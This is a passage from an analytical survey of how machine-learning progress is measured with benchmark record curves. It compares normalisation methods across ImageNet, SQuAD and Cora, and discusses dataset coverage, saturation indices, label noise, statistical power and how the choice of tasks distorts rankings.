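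### Graph-learning progress up to 2020

Comparisons with features-only models are better evidence of progress than the record curves. By 2020, using links gave graph networks a clear advantage on several tasks, with leads of about 16 points on ogbn-arxiv and 10 on NCI1 under controlled conditions. They showed no such advantage on PROTEINS or ENZYMES, so claims about graph learning have to specify the dataset.

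The curves are much less useful for measuring the yearly pace of progress. In Ritzert's sample, only 36.4% of papers from 2017 usually reported the spread of their results, compared with about 80% since 2022. Readers therefore cannot tell whether many early records beat the previous ones by more than chance. OGB's larger tests and reporting rules made such judgements easier, but its results before 2021 cover too short a time to establish a trend. Researchers would need to retrain the main designs from 2016 to 2020 on OGB's splits, with equal tuning, to estimate the pace in those years. The results for GCN and GIN suggest that the improvement credited to new designs would then be considerably smaller than in the published curves.

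## Methods for comparing progress across fields

The published record on SQuAD 1.1 rose by 42 points in 28 months, and the published record on Cora rose by 10 points in 52 months. These figures don't show that reading comprehension advanced faster than graph learning, because the two tests use different metrics and the SQuAD series started from a much lower score. Researchers have tried four ways of making such series comparable, but each discards information needed to compare rates of progress.

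### Gains as a share of the total gain

The method of Ott and colleagues needs only the series itself. They divide the gain of each new record by the whole distance between the first and last results:

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A)

Rᵢ is the new record, Rᵢ₋₁ the previous one, A the first result on the benchmark and M the last record. This avoids finding a floor and a ceiling for each benchmark, which would have been impractical for the 3,765 benchmarks in the dataset.

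The formula gives some odd results for the series in earlier sections. AlexNet lowered the error rate of the ImageNet contest winner by 9.4 points, out of a total fall of 26.0 between 2010 and 2017, so its share is 36%. GCN raised the Cora record by 5.8 points, out of a total rise of 9.8, so its share is 59%. GCN's step looks much larger than AlexNet's, although it was smaller in points, error reduction and log-odds. It looks large because the Cora record rose so little afterwards. The share also changes as new records are set. In 2017, when GAT held the Cora record, GCN's share was 79%.

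Ott and colleagues compared the shapes of curves by rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1 and grouping them with a self-organising map, a neural network that places similar items close together. They used only curves with at least five records over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, some of which have several metrics.

| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43% |
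| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sharp rise | 241 | 22% |

Every curve ends at the same height, so the curves don't show the size of the gain. A benchmark on which accuracy rose from 50% to 95% can have the same curve as one on which it rose from 94.0% to 94.5%. The team also resampled the curves to a common length before grouping them, which seems to remove their duration. The groups therefore show only whether the gains came early or late in a benchmark's life, and they cover vision and language but not graph learning.

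The study also maps relative gains by month. Work on image classification was intense from 2013, while relative gains in language were modest until a cluster of large ones in 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues suggest that language abilities may have jumped in those years. BERT's results make that plausible, but the formula would produce some clustering anyway, because the relative gains on a benchmark always add up to 1. They average one half on a benchmark with three records and one tenth on a benchmark with eleven. Researchers launched many language benchmarks in 2018 and 2019, and new benchmarks with few records have large relative gains whatever the models can do.

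### Scaling to human performance

Kiela and colleagues used people as the common reference point in *Dynabench* (2021), which introduced a platform where people write new test items to defeat current models. Its opening chart, which other publications have often reused, shows progress on several benchmarks relative to a human baseline. A 2023 update by the company Contextual AI gives the formula:

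scaled score = (X − H) / |S − H|

Scores are rescaled as (X − H)/(H − S), where X is a model's score, H is the human baseline and S is the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Each curve therefore starts at −1 and reaches 0 when a model matches the human baseline. On GLUE, where S is 70.0 and H is 87.1, BERT's 80.5 becomes −0.39 and XLNet's 88.4 becomes +0.08.

Unlike Ott and colleagues' method, this method keeps some information about the size of improvements, because a curve that stops at −0.5 has covered half the distance to the human baseline. But the unit differs between benchmarks, with a distance of 1 equal to 17 points on GLUE and 40 on SQuAD 1.1. Any weakness in the human baseline also affects the results. The next table applies the method to the ImageNet contest winners, starting from the 2010 winner and using the three human error rates from Russakovsky and colleagues'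 annotators.

| Human error rate | 2012 winner | 2015 winner | 2017 winner | First winner ahead of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0% (second annotator) | −0.27 | +0.52 | +0.60 | 2013 |
| 5.1% (first annotator) | −0.49 | +0.07 | +0.12 | 2015 |
| 2.4% (either annotator correct) | −0.54 | −0.05 | +0.01 | 2017 |

The date when models overtook people shifts by four years depending on which of the three human figures is used, although the models' scores are the same in every row. None of the human figures is precise enough to settle the date.

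The starting point matters almost as much, because a weak first baseline makes the early part of a curve steep. The SQuAD 1.1 curve starts from a logistic regression at 51.0, so the record of 77.8 five months later becomes −0.33. If the curve started from Match-LSTM's 70.3, the same score would be only −0.64.

Models took up to 15 months to pass the human baseline on GLUE and up to 20 on SuperGLUE, according to the dates in their own papers. Contextual AI's post says that models saturated GLUE within a year and SuperGLUE even faster, which these dates don't support if saturation means passing that baseline. The post also reports slightly gentler slopes on newer language benchmarks. It attributes them partly to harder tests and partly to a change in procedure, because researchers had begun to test models with few or no training examples for the task. Curves from before and after that change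 measure different things.

Fields outside language and vision often have no human baseline against which to scale results. The Cora series has none, and a meaningful one would be hard to define because a person could read the papers, while the models receive only word lists and citations.

### An index of thousands of benchmarks

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, combine benchmarks much as a stock index combines share prices. They took 8,858 pairs of a task and a dataset from Papers With Code. When a score X beats the old record X*, its improvement Z is

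Z = X/X* − 1, if higher scores are better

Z = 1 − X/X*, if lower scores are better

For each day, they average the improvements, with more weight on benchmarks that have more reported results. They then adjust for the number of benchmarks involved:

daily growth = average Z × (benchmarks improved that day / benchmarks added in the past year)

The index is the product of the daily values of (1 + daily growth). If four benchmarks improve by an average of 5% on a given day, and 100 new benchmarks appeared in the past year, the index rises by 0.2% that day.

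By this measure, progress in machine learning has doubled roughly every two and a half to three years, while AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten. Douglas and Verstyuk relate these rates to computing power and the number of researchers.

The size of an improvement in the index depends on whether results are recorded as accuracy or error, so a doubling of the index doesn't mean that models became twice as good at anything. GCN raised accuracy on Cora from 75.7% to 81.5%, which counts as a 7.7% improvement. Recorded as a fall in the error rate from 24.3% to 18.5%, the same result would count as 24%. On Penn Treebank, the fall in perplexity from 78.4 to 69.0 between 2014 and 2016 counts as 12%, which is larger than GCN's improvement in accuracy but smaller than its improvement in error rate.

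Game scores are also hard to compare with accuracy, because a video game score can rise tenfold while an accuracy of 50% can at most double. Atari games are the examples for three of the ten jumps that Douglas and Verstyuk label on their chart.

Douglas and Verstyuk also designed the index to grow when new benchmarks appear, so that it can keep rising after models reach the limit on old ones. A burst of new datasets can therefore register as progress even if models have not changed. But each new benchmark also increases the formula's divisor for the following year, which slows the index's growth. In the example above, the same four improvements would raise the index by 0.4% if only 50 benchmarks had arrived in the past year. The net effect is hard to work out because the published formula doesn't define the improvement for a benchmark's first result, which has no earlier record to beat. They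 define simpler versions without this adjustment but prefer the one with it.

The doubling time is therefore best understood as a combined measure of benchmarking activity and improvement across machine learning as a whole. Anyone could compute the index separately for vision, language and graphs, but differences in metrics and in the supply of new benchmarks would distort each field's index by a different amount.

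### One ability scale for models and benchmarks

The fourth method simultaneously estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. It uses the formula of Ho and colleagues, σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Their study led to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI updates as new results come in. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the slope using two benchmarks of equal difficulty: WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, which tests them on visual puzzles.

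| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Gain in points | 20 | 47 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The same improvement in a model adds more than twice as many points on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't remove the difference, because a gain in log-odds is the benchmark's slope multiplied by the gain in capability. If this description of scores is right, neither points nor log-odds give comparable rates of progress on two benchmarks unless their slopes are known.

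For recent models, the method gives a longer series than any single benchmark could. Ho and colleagues find that the capability of the best models grew by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI now sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Even among general-purpose models, a single score hides some differences. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

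The method depends on models with scores on several of the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of possible model-benchmark pairs, and dropped any model with three scores or fewer. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. For 2012 to 2020, there are hardly any such models outside language processing. Ho and colleagues' list includes 11 benchmarks from before 2021, the oldest from 2016. Ten are language tests and the other is ARC-AGI. The list includes neither ImageNet nor any graph benchmark.

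Adding those benchmarks would not help. Suppose one set of models took only image tests and another took only language tests. Adding 5 to the capability of every image model and the difficulty of every image test leaves each difference C − D, and so every predicted score, unchanged. The data therefore cannot show whether the image models of 2015 were more or less capable than the language models of that year. Rates of progress cannot be compared either, because doubling every image capability and difficulty while halving the slopes of the image tests also leaves the predictions unchanged but doubles the apparent pace. Ho and colleagues resolve both ambiguities by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, which works only if shared models connect all the others to it. Software would still produce a comparison between disconnected fields, but the settings of the fit would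 determine the result.

A scale for language alone is more realistic from late 2018, when researchers began testing BERT and its successors on shared benchmarks such as SQuAD, GLUE and, later, SuperGLUE. Even then, they retrained a separate copy of the model for each task, so BERT's scores on two tests came from two different networks. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that highly specialised models may rank low on the index despite being very capable in their own area. Nearly every model of the period was specialised in this way.

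### ImageNet, SQuAD and Cora side by side

None of the four methods yields rates for all three fields, so the next table uses the basic scales instead. It gives the average yearly rate between the first and last records of each series, calculated from more than one starting date where possible. The ImageNet rows use top-1 accuracy and whole years. The SQuAD rows treat F1 as an accuracy, which is only roughly right. The table omits GLUE and BLEU because their log-odds have no clear meaning.

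| Series | Period | Points a year | Errors removed a year | Log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, supplied images only | 2012–2020 | 3.3 | 12% | 0.18 |
| ImageNet, supplied images only | 2015–2020 | 1.4 | 8% | 0.10 |
| ImageNet, extra data allowed | 2015–2020 | 2.0 | 12% | 0.15 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016–October 2018 | 18.1 | 57% | 1.10 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | November 2016–October 2018 | 8.0 | 46% | 0.71 |
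| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018–June 2020 | 12.2 | 47% | 0.80 |
| Cora | March 2016–July 2020 | 2.3 | 11% | 0.15 |
| Cora | September 2016–July 2020 | 1.0 | 6% | 0.08 |

Scores on the reading tests rose fastest on every scale and from every starting date. Even the slower of the two SQuAD 1.1 rows shows faster progress than ImageNet's fastest years, 2012 to 2015, when top-1 accuracy rose by 6.5 points a year and log-odds by 0.31.

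This ranking of the curves is solid, but it is weaker evidence about progress in the fields. Measured in log-odds, SQuAD improved 2.3 times as fast as ImageNet did in its best years, and the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI differ by a slightly larger factor. Nobody has estimated slopes for SQuAD, ImageNet and Cora on a common scale, so unequal slopes could explain SQuAD's lead.

The age of the tests also affects the comparison. Published models gained 27 of SQuAD 1.1's 42 points in the first five months. That is little time to invent new methods, so much of the gain probably came from applying existing neural networks to a new dataset. ImageNet had already been through two contests by 2012, so its series contains less of this catching up. The result also applies only to reading tests, not to language processing in general. The English-to-German translation record rose by 2.3 BLEU points a year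 between February 2014 and June 2017, but that figure can't be soundly placed in the table.

Whether ImageNet or Cora shows more progress depends on the start dates, the scale and whether results using extra data count. Over the longest period for each, ImageNet improves more on all three scales, but its series includes the rapid gains of 2012 to 2015, before Cora's begins. If ImageNet starts in 2015 and only results using the supplied images count, Cora improves more on all three. If results using extra data also count, Cora leads in points, ImageNet leads very slightly in error reduction, and the two are level in log-odds. Starting Cora six months later, with GCN instead of Planetoid, puts ImageNet ahead again on every scale.

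The choice of scale affects the ranking only when two fields are nearly level. The starting date and the rule on extra data matter much more. For example, if the Cora series starts with iterative classification in 2003, its record rises by only 0.6 points a year.

Cora's figures are also less precise than ImageNet's because its test set has only 1,000 papers. An error of one point in the total gain since GCN would change the yearly rate by a quarter. The table therefore does not show whether graph learning or image classification advanced faster in the second half of the period.

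### How complete the records are

Ott and colleagues also checked the coverage of Papers With Code, on which both their study and Douglas and Verstyuk's index depend. They chose ten vision and ten language datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. In a random sample of 365 citing papers, 14 set a new record. At that rate, the whole collection should contain about 291 such papers. Papers With Code included record results from 95 papers, or 33% of that estimate.

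That estimate depends on 14 papers. The usual 95% interval for 14 out of 365 puts coverage between about 20% and 54%. The description of the audit is also ambiguous. At one point it defines the papers of interest as those with records missing from the site, but later it treats the 14 as all papers with records. If the 14 were only the papers with missing records, coverage would be about 25%. The audit included no graph datasets. Ott and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that the papers missing from the site mostly had few citations.

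Missing records distort the shape of a curve more than its overall rise. If a list includes the first and last records but omits those in between, the average yearly rate stays the same, but several small steps appear as one large jump. The missing 2015 results in Eckersley and Nasser's translation list had this effect. Such gaps could move a curve from Ott and colleagues' steady group into the group with late bursts.

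Many series are too short to classify. Only about half of the benchmarks in Ott and colleagues' data had results at three or more dates, and only 17% met the requirements for grouping by shape. The remaining evidence comes from popular benchmarks, where results may have improved faster because more people worked on them.

The metrics on Papers With Code are another source of error. Blagec and colleagues examined 32,209 results on 2,298 datasets that the site held in mid-2020. Contributors had used 812 metric names, including 63 variants of the name for F1. The team reduced the list to 187 distinct metrics but could not match 271 of the names, such as "All" and "Test", to any of them. Some names were ambiguous even in the original papers. "AUC" can refer to two different curves, and researchers use two formulas for the F1 averaged over classes. Ott and colleagues found 87 metrics for which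 higher values seemed to be better on some benchmarks and worse on others, so they had to correct the direction by hand.

For 77.2% of the datasets, contributors had reported only one metric. Accuracy was the most common, reported for 38% of the datasets and usually alone. With only one metric, readers can't check whether another would show the same pace of progress. On ImageNet, single networks from AlexNet in 2012 to ResNet-152 in 2015 removed 19% of top-1 errors a year but 33% of top-5 errors, even though both figures cover the same networks, images and years. This difference is larger than any gap between ImageNet and Cora in the table above.

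### Papers With Code after 2025

Papers With Code began in 2018 as a community project and joined Facebook's AI division in 2019, with a promise that it would remain neutral and free. It disappeared in mid-2025. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) report in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* that the lost material includes historical benchmark tables and links to independent code, and that it cannot be fully recovered. The original papers are no substitute because outside contributors had supplied many of the entries.

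An article by the online-course company Coursera dates the closure to July 2025 and says the data remain public. Both accounts can be true if copies of the data survive without the working site and all its links. The loss for 2012 to 2020 is probably limited, because Ott and colleagues built their database from an official copy dated July 2022 and deposited that database in a public archive. Researchers can still recompute the older curves, but contributors can no longer correct them on the original site.

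Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that it would continue the project on its own platform. López-Moreno and colleagues note that the platform accepts results only for models that are publicly available there and work with its testing software. Papers With Code had accepted results from anywhere, so many models from before 2020 would be missing from the new record unless someone uploaded them.

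In May 2026 Niels Rogge of Hugging Face launched a separate revival under the old name. A week later it had about 3,000 results, according to *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026), less than a tenth of what the original held in mid-2020. Rogge was adding results gradually, starting with models in the company's software library, which favours recent models. By August the site also had its own search engine, described in *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (2026).

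Ritzert has built a leaderboard specifically for graph learning and plans to add new papers every week. For each dataset, it plots the record over time beside the best GCN and features-only results. No comparable archive covers the older image and language benchmark series.

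## How saturation and the choice of datasets change the curves

A record curve goes flat when no new result beats the old one. Ott and colleagues name three possible causes: scores are already near the test's maximum, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest in the benchmark. A fourth possible cause is that models are still improving, but by less than the test can measure. The curve looks the same in all four cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

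WNLI, the pronoun task in GLUE, is a fairly clear case of methods stalling, because no system beat the 65.1% baseline until researchers found a way to generate more training examples.

CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret. In Eckersley and Nasser's list, none of the 29 results after February 2015 beat the existing record. Scores had room to rise, since a 2018 model reached 98.4%. Researchers were still interested, given the number of attempts, and methods were improving, with residual networks introduced in those years. The record was probably unusually high for its time, through luck or merit, and better general designs took years to pass it.

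When a benchmark's record stops improving, plotting every result, not only the records, helps to show whether researchers had lost interest or were still trying and falling short. An absence of results suggests that they had moved on. Ott and colleagues find that from 2019 a large number of language benchmarks had no new record. But their count combines benchmarks that had no results with those whose results fell short of the record, so it cannot show how many benchmarks researchers had abandoned.

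### Differences too small to detect

A test set is a sample, and a different sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. For accuracy p on n items, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

| | Cora | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 90% |
| Test items | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Standard error of one score | 1.2 points | 0.13 points |
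| Gap needed to separate two models | 3.4 points | 0.4 points |

The last row applies the usual 95% test and treats the two scores as coming from separate samples. By that standard, no Cora record after GCN clearly beat the previous one. GAT gained 1.5 points, GRAND 2.4, and GCNII 0.1, which is a single paper in the test set. Even ImageNet is too small for some comparisons, such as ViT-H/14's lead of about 0.15 points over Noisy Student in 2020.

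This calculation is too strict when both models take the same test. With separate samples, one model might get easier items than the other, and the formula allows for that. On a shared test both models face the same items, and those that both get right or both get wrong have no effect on the gap. Only the disagreements matter. If b items are right for the first model alone and c for the second alone, the standard error of the gap is

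√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose two models score 82% and 84% on Cora and disagree on 60 papers, of which the first gets 20 right and the second 40. The standard error of the difference is 0.8 points if the results are paired by paper, compared with 1.7 if they are treated as separate samples. Pairing makes the two-point gap 2.6 standard errors instead of 1.2, which is enough to count as a real difference on this test.

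A paired comparison requires each model's answer to every item, which a table of scores doesn't include. Even with those answers, the comparison wouldn't show how the results would change with another training run or another split. On Cora, the gap between GAT and GCN changed by two points when Shchur and colleagues used a different split.

The same proportional reduction in errors becomes harder to detect as scores rise. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) notes that going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors, 5%, as going from 80% to 81%. A few thousand test items are typically enough to detect the gain from 80% to 81%. The number needed grows with how often the two models disagree and shrinks with the square of the gap between their scores. If the disagreement rate and the gap are both a tenth as large near the top, the test needs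 about ten times as many items, which means tens of thousands.

Language benchmarks often had smaller test sets. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) calculated how often typical experiments would detect a real improvement. For several GLUE tasks, they found that most attempted comparisons with the state of the art had too few test items to do so reliably. In translation, a typical test of 2,000 sentences had about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of one BLEU point.

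Noise between training runs can also produce a flat stretch. Suppose a design averages 82.0% over repeated runs, but its developers publish a lucky run at 83.0%. A later design that averages 82.8% is better, but it would usually leave the record unchanged. The curve would then overstate the first design's gain and show none for the second.

### Wrong labels near the ceiling

Wrong labels make progress look slower than it is, well before a curve goes flat. Suppose 2% of a test's labels are wrong and a model's reported error rate halves, from 10% to 5%. The wrong labels account for two percentage points of both figures, so the error that a better model could remove fell from 8% to 3%, a reduction of 62.5%.

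The distortion grows as the fixable error shrinks. In the next table, each new model halves the fixable error on the same test.

| Model | Fixable error | Reported error | Share of reported error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 10% | |
| Second | 4% | 6% | 40% |
| Third | 2% | 4% | 33% |
| Fourth | 1% | 3% | 25% |
| Fifth | 0.5% | 2.5% | 17% |

Progress here is defined as steady, but it appears to slow at every step in the reported figures. Converting the figures to log-odds doesn't solve the problem, because that conversion is only suitable if 100% is possible.

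Real series show the same effect. Between the 2017 and 2018 models in the CIFAR-10 table, the error rate fell from 2.9% to 1.6%, a 45% reduction. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed that at least 0.54% of the test set is mislabeled. Subtracting 0.54 percentage points from both error rates makes the reduction about 55%.

These corrections assume that a good model never repeats a wrong label. Some models learn to repeat labelling mistakes, which makes the ceiling less firm. Suppose the first model in the example above repeats none of the wrong labels and the later one, at 5%, repeats half of them. The later model is then actually wrong on 5% of the items: 4% that have correct labels and 1% where it repeats a wrong one. True error falls from 8% to 5% between the two models, a reduction of 37.5%, which is less than both the reported 50% and the corrected 62.5%. Correcting a curve exactly therefore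 requires rescoring the models on better labels, not just estimating how many labels are wrong.

### A saturation index for 60 language benchmarks

Researchers have often called benchmarks saturated without stating their criteria. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can't reliably separate the top models and their scores are near the highest achievable. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation, which differs from stagnation in the sense of a halt in new records.

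Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth best models with the expected noise. For scores s₁ and s₅ on a test with n items:

noise = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / noise

index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The noise is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

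The formula divides by √n where the usual standard error would divide by n, so it treats the 500 problems as if there were only about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose this so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. Dividing by the full 500 would give MATH-500 a noise of 0.7 points and an index of 0.14, which counts as low. The choice matters most for large tests. With 10,000 items and scores around 90%, the index is high if the top five models are within about 2.5 points of one another, although an ordinary significance test could distinguish models 0.8 points apart.

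Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and WMT translation tests. They found high or very high saturation on 29, with 14 in the very high band. When they recalculated the index with the full n, the ranking stayed similar (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by saturation, but the finding that nearly half are saturated depends heavily on the formula.

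The index also cannot show whether models have reached a test's ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of each benchmark's ceiling, so they used the best score so far, which the best model always matches. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe it as a case of stagnation, and the same may be true of an unknown number of the other 28 benchmarks.

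Their findings on what makes a benchmark saturate are mixed:

| Property | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% saturated if under 24 months old, 54.5% if over 60 months | The trend is not statistically significant |
| Test size | Larger tests have lower indices | Test size is part of the formula |
| Hidden test data | No clear difference from public tests | Only 4 of the 60 tests are private |
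| Answer format | No clear difference between multiple choice and free answers | The groups may differ in other ways |
| Who wrote the items | Expert-written tests saturate less at similar ages | The groups differ in average age |

Age and test size remained the most consistent predictors in a regression that included the other properties. The age effect is plausible, because researchers have had longer to tune models to an old test. Another 2026 survey, *EvalSafetyGap*, reasonably treats it as suggestive rather than as a law of benchmark ageing. The true effect could also be larger than measured, because Akhtar and colleagues included only benchmarks with fairly current results, which excludes old tests that researchers dropped once they were saturated.

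The result for test size is less informative because, for any given gap between models, the formula gives a larger test a lower index. Larger tests do measure small gaps better, but this is already built into the formula, so the association between test size and the index is not independent evidence for it.

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding test data does not by itself prevent saturation, but four private tests are too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Secrecy can stop models from training on the answers, but good models may still all approach the maximum score, leaving little difference between the best ones.

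*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a simpler definition that gives quite different answers. It counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%, and finds that models had reached this mark on nearly all the pre-2025 reasoning tests it covers. LiveBench, at 79%, would fall just short. CIFAR-10 would have been saturated before deep networks, because a method with random features scores 85.6% on it. Yet the error rate in the CIFAR-10 table then fell from 11.5% to 1.6% in six years, so a fixed threshold is a poor guide to whether a test can still measure progress.

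### Concentration on a few datasets

Saturation depends partly on how many researchers work on the same test. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, took data for 2015 to 2020 from Papers With Code and counted how often papers on each of 133 tasks used each available dataset. They summarised the inequality with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one.

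By 2020 the median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60 for dataset use. With the small-sample correction that Koch and colleagues apply, a task with four datasets would have this value if one were used 70 times and the others 10 times each. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the five years. The rise was weaker in language processing, where the choice of statistical model determines whether the coefficient appears to rise or fall.

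Dataset use was concentrated because researchers used new datasets less, even though there was no shortage of them. In more than half of the tasks, at least 62.5% of the different datasets in use had been created specifically for that task. But in at least half of the computer vision tasks, datasets made for another task accounted for 71.9% or more of dataset use. In half of the language tasks, they accounted for less than 27.4%.

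The most popular datasets also came from few institutions. Twelve had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all use, or seven if the CIFAR datasets are included. Koch and colleagues see good reasons for some concentration, since researchers need common tests to compare their work and large datasets are expensive to make. Their data have the same gaps as Papers With Code.

A benchmark that attracts more attempts can produce higher records even if the models are no better. Suppose the scores of equally good models vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 10 models will score about 0.8 points above their average, and the best of 100 about 1.3 points above it. Ten times as many attempts therefore add about half a point to the record, which is trivial compared with AlexNet's gain but large compared with the gain from a typical new ImageNet record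 in 2020.

The well-known curves come from a small and unusual group of tests. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular vision and language datasets with 20 unpopular ones, all with first results in 2018. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own leaderboard, compared with 0% of the unpopular ones, and 50% had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20%. Progress on unpopular datasets may have been slower because fewer people tuned models for them, but most have too few results to tell.

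### Rankings that change with the tasks

When a benchmark averages several tasks, its creators' choice of tasks can determine which model ranks first. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues recalculated the average scores of about 55 models for every possible selection of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

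The choice of tasks also affects how models rank on other benchmarks. VTAB, a vision benchmark, combines 19 tasks that range from naming flowers to estimating distances. When 32 models were ranked by a single task, the order matched the ranking by overall score for about 80% of pairs of models, on average. On some tasks the two rankings mostly disagreed. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for transformers that handle long inputs, leaving out one task sometimes changed which model ranked first.

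This finding is compatible with the stable rankings on rebuilt ImageNet tests because the comparisons are different. The rebuilt tests kept the same task, and the models ranged from AlexNet to the best of 2018. Dehghani and colleagues changed the task, and many of their SuperGLUE models were transformers that differed only in details. Noise alone can reorder close competitors, and the analysis does not separate noise from real differences in what models do well. It shows that a narrow lead on an average is weak evidence of a better model, but not that BERT's large lead on GLUE depended on a lucky choice of tasks.

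Dehghani and colleagues suspect that GLUE's tasks influenced which designs researchers pursued. By their count, seven of the eight tasks involve comparing two pieces of text. Transformers suit this format because they can relate every word in one text to every word in the other. They also checked highly cited papers (more than 500 citations each) on improving pretrained language models, and all of them reported GLUE results. They suggest that other tasks might have encouraged other designs, such as convolutional networks for text. Nobody can test this directly, and transformers have since succeeded on so many kinds of task that GLUE can't be the main reason for their success.

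An established benchmark can also hide a promising new design at first, because its competitors have had years of tuning. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) cites a collection of training details that added about four points to the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 in 2018 and put it ahead of newer designs. A new kind of network without such refinements may start below the record even if it has more potential. The record curve then stays flat while researchers are making an important change.

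### Who sets the records

Records also depend on who takes part. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, analysed about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 and SQuAD 1.1. They grouped researchers and institutions into communities and found that those that combined universities with companies, included several institutions and kept working on a benchmark were more likely to improve its record. AI Watch's *AI research* (2021), a summary from the European Commission, adds that the presence of a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook made success more likely.

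Large companies have more computing power, which probably explains part of this. But strong groups may also choose benchmarks where they expect to do well, so the association doesn't show how much their participation raised the scores. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the popular benchmarks they selected. If a few strong groups set most of the records on a benchmark, its curve can flatten just because they move to other work.

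Companies now have even more influence over which benchmark curves exist. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) counts 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025, and argues that these choices serve marketing more than scientific evaluation. A developer can stop reporting a benchmark at any time, which would end a series built from its release announcements whether or not the benchmark was saturated.

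### Keeping or replacing a full test

When models approach the maximum score on a test, researchers can keep using it or move to a harder one. This choice changes the apparent pace of progress even if models improve steadily. The next table uses the formula of Ho and colleagues with a slope of 1. It assumes that capability rises by one unit a year and that the harder test is three units more difficult.

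| Year | Old test | Harder test | Chart that switches in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 12% | 73% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 88% |
| 4 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 98% | 73% | 73% |
| 6 | 99% | 88% | 88% |

On the old test alone, progress seems to have almost stopped, because the yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 1. The last column seems to show two periods of rapid progress with a setback between them. Switching tests shows only the steep middle part of each curve, where the same improvement adds the most points.

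The SQuAD series follows the second pattern. The same model scored almost 20 points lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1, and the record on version 2.0 then rose by 24.4 points in two years. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* suggests that such drops in recent reasoning tests may occur because the new test is harder, or because the old test's items were in the models' training data, inflating their earlier scores. A drop alone does not show which explanation is right.

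Scaling scores to human performance, as in the chart from *Dynabench*, makes the bursts more striking, because each replacement benchmark adds a line that climbs from the bottom however good models already are. Benchmark creators also tend to choose tasks on which current models do badly, as they did for SuperGLUE. Some first scores are low because researchers have not yet tuned models for the new task, which they can do quickly without a general advance.

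ImageNet follows the first pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports that the best accuracy on ImageNet was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points in 2022. Vanessa Parli, a member of the team behind the figures, says there isn't really any improvement to be made on such benchmarks. Saturation could explain the small gain, but so could researchers losing interest in the benchmark, and 0.1 points is smaller than ImageNet's sampling error. The small gain is poor evidence that AI was slowing down in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

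To connect an old test to its replacement, researchers need to run the same models on both. In the table above, the year-4 model scores 95% on one test and 50% on the other, so the tests differ in difficulty by three units. One such model is enough only if the two tests have the same slope, which researchers can check by running several models of different strength.

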